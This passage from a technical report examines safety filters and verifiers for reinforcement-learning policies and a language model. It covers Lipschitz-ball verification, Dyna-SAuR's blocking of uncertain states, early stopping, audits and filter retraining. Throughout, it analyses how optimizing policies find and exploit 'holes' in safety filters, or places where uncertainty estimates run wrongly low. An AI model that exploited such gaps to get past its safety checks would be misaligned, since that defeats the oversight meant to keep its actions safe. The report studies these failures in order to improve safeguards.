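This proof holds only if L is not set too low. Scrivens calculated provable values for networks with up to 17,408 parameters, but at that size the safe radius is only 0.00003. The main test instead used 2.5 times the largest value seen in a few hundred trial changes. Such an estimate can be too low when there are many dimensions, because random directions are rarely close to the most dangerous one. If the path responds to only one direction in 240 dimensions, the largest of 250 random trials will typically show about a fifth of the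 true value, and multiplying by 2.5 brings this to about half. Scrivens did not test changes chosen by an adversary, and a policy under search pressure may be more likely than random changes to find the dangerous direction.

To make larger changes, the system can move to a new point inside the ball, run the full simulation again, and build a new ball there. With ten balls in a row, a simulated robot arm improved its reward by 4.31 without any false accepts. When Scrivens added obstacles, one run in five made six false accepts in 400 checks, which could not have happened if m and L had been correct. The safety margin in a typical run with obstacles also shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, because the best-performing paths ran close to the obstacles.

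Scrivens also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, during 200 steps of further training. "Safe" meant passing a test of ten adversarial prompts. The verifier accepted 79% of the steps without running the test, and the model passed all 42 tests that the verifier required. With a stricter test of 50 prompts, the verifier accepted almost the same share of steps, but the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and its final version also failed. Using the verifier means giving up large changes, relying on an estimated L for big models, and having a safety guarantee only in the situations that the full test covers.

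### Blocking actions whose results are uncertain

A developer who can't prove a filter safe can keep the policy away from situations where the filter is unreliable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, Dyna-SAuR, that does this. Several neural networks learn to predict the robot's next state, and their combined prediction spreads out when they disagree. If the spread exceeds a limit, the filter treats the situation as if the robot had failed.

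The filter trains on simulated runs, where it earns 1 point for each step in the region that is both safe and predictable and receives a large penalty for leaving it. A smaller penalty discourages it from blocking more actions than necessary. When it blocks an action, it substitutes the nearest one it allows. As the robot collects data, the predictions improve and the permitted region grows, so the policy's search can expand only into areas the model has learned to predict.

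Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods compared. On a task with a cart and a pole, it had at most one failure per run and earned more reward than the two other safety methods. On a task with a simulated walking robot, it earned about as much as the better of those two. A method that ignored safety earned more on both tasks. The walking robot performed well but stopped improving, and its permitted region grew less clearly than the cart's. Dyna-SAuR also needs some data from the real system before it starts.

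The experiments did not isolate the effect of blocking uncertain situations, so this blocking may account for much of the hundredfold reduction or only some of it. The researchers did remove other parts of the method, such as the extra practice near earlier failures, and the number of failures rose without that practice.

Disagreement also misses some errors, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same confident mistake. The filter would then let the policy continue. The uncertainty estimate is also learned, so a policy that gains from unsafe actions could search for places where the estimate is wrongly low. These experiments did not test for such a search, because falling did not appear to help with either task.

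### Stopping optimization early

A developer can also sample fewer candidates or end training before the policy reaches a hole in the filter. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, but the simple model of best-of-n sampling shows how much reward this might give up. Suppose the rewards of safe actions follow a bell curve and one in a million of the actions the filter passes is in the hole. The middle column below shows the average reward of the best safe sample, in standard deviations above the mean.

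| Samples (n) | Reward of the best safe sample | Chance of selecting the hole |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 63% |

Stopping at 10,000 samples instead of a million gives up about a fifth of the gain from choosing among safe actions, and makes it 63 times less likely that any sample falls in the hole. This is a good trade because reward rises slowly with the number of samples, while the risk rises almost in proportion to it. The loss of reward could be much greater in a task where the best safe strategy is very rare.

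Knowing when to stop training the policy is harder. In Road Runner, stopping early would have prevented most of the deaths, but the policy would also have missed whatever safe skills it learned later. Nobody could have told from its score when to stop, because the score kept rising.

Regular audits of accepted actions would give a better signal. If 300 randomly chosen actions are all safe, the 3/n bound limits the policy's current unsafe share to about 1%. But the policy can change quickly between audits, as in the earlier KL example, where halving the penalty put more than half of the policy's actions in the hole. An audit before that change would probably have found no unsafe actions, and by the next audit the policy would already have depended on the hole. Audits therefore need to be frequent relative to the speed of training, and the developer should save earlier versions of the policy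 to return to.

### Updating the filter as the policy changes

The other option is to keep training and update the filter on the policy's newest behavior. In every round, Dyna-SAuR retrains the filter from scratch on simulated runs that combine the latest policy's actions, with some noise added, and purely random actions. The latest policy's actions give the filter data on the behavior the search is moving toward, while the random actions help keep it from learning about only one policy. The filter must pass an evaluation in simulation before the policy starts training again. The large reduction in failures is encouraging, but the comparison did not include a version with an unchanged filter, so it does not measure the effect of the updates.

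Scrivens compared a fixed gate with one that retrained every 50 steps, using the small network that steered around obstacles. On average, the fixed gate accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. The retrained gate accepted 2% of unsafe changes but only 1% of safe ones. A developer who tracked only the unsafe changes would have thought it was working well. The retrained gate rejected everything after step 42, before its first retraining, so the updates did not cause the collapse, but they did not reverse it either.

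Updating the filter helps only if an independent oracle correctly labels the newly accepted actions throughout training. On a real robot, each new label may require an actual failure.

Each update also gives the policy an incentive to find the next hole. In the KL model, optimizing the policy only slightly harder can cancel the effect of making a hole ten times rarer. An update should last longer if it removes the reward for unsafe behavior, a reward the touchdown robots never had.

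The walking robot's repairs suggest that a developer should test each updated filter on its old holes and on cases it used to handle correctly. The developer also has to base any statistical bound on new tests, because three million clean tests of the old filter do not count as tests of the updated one.
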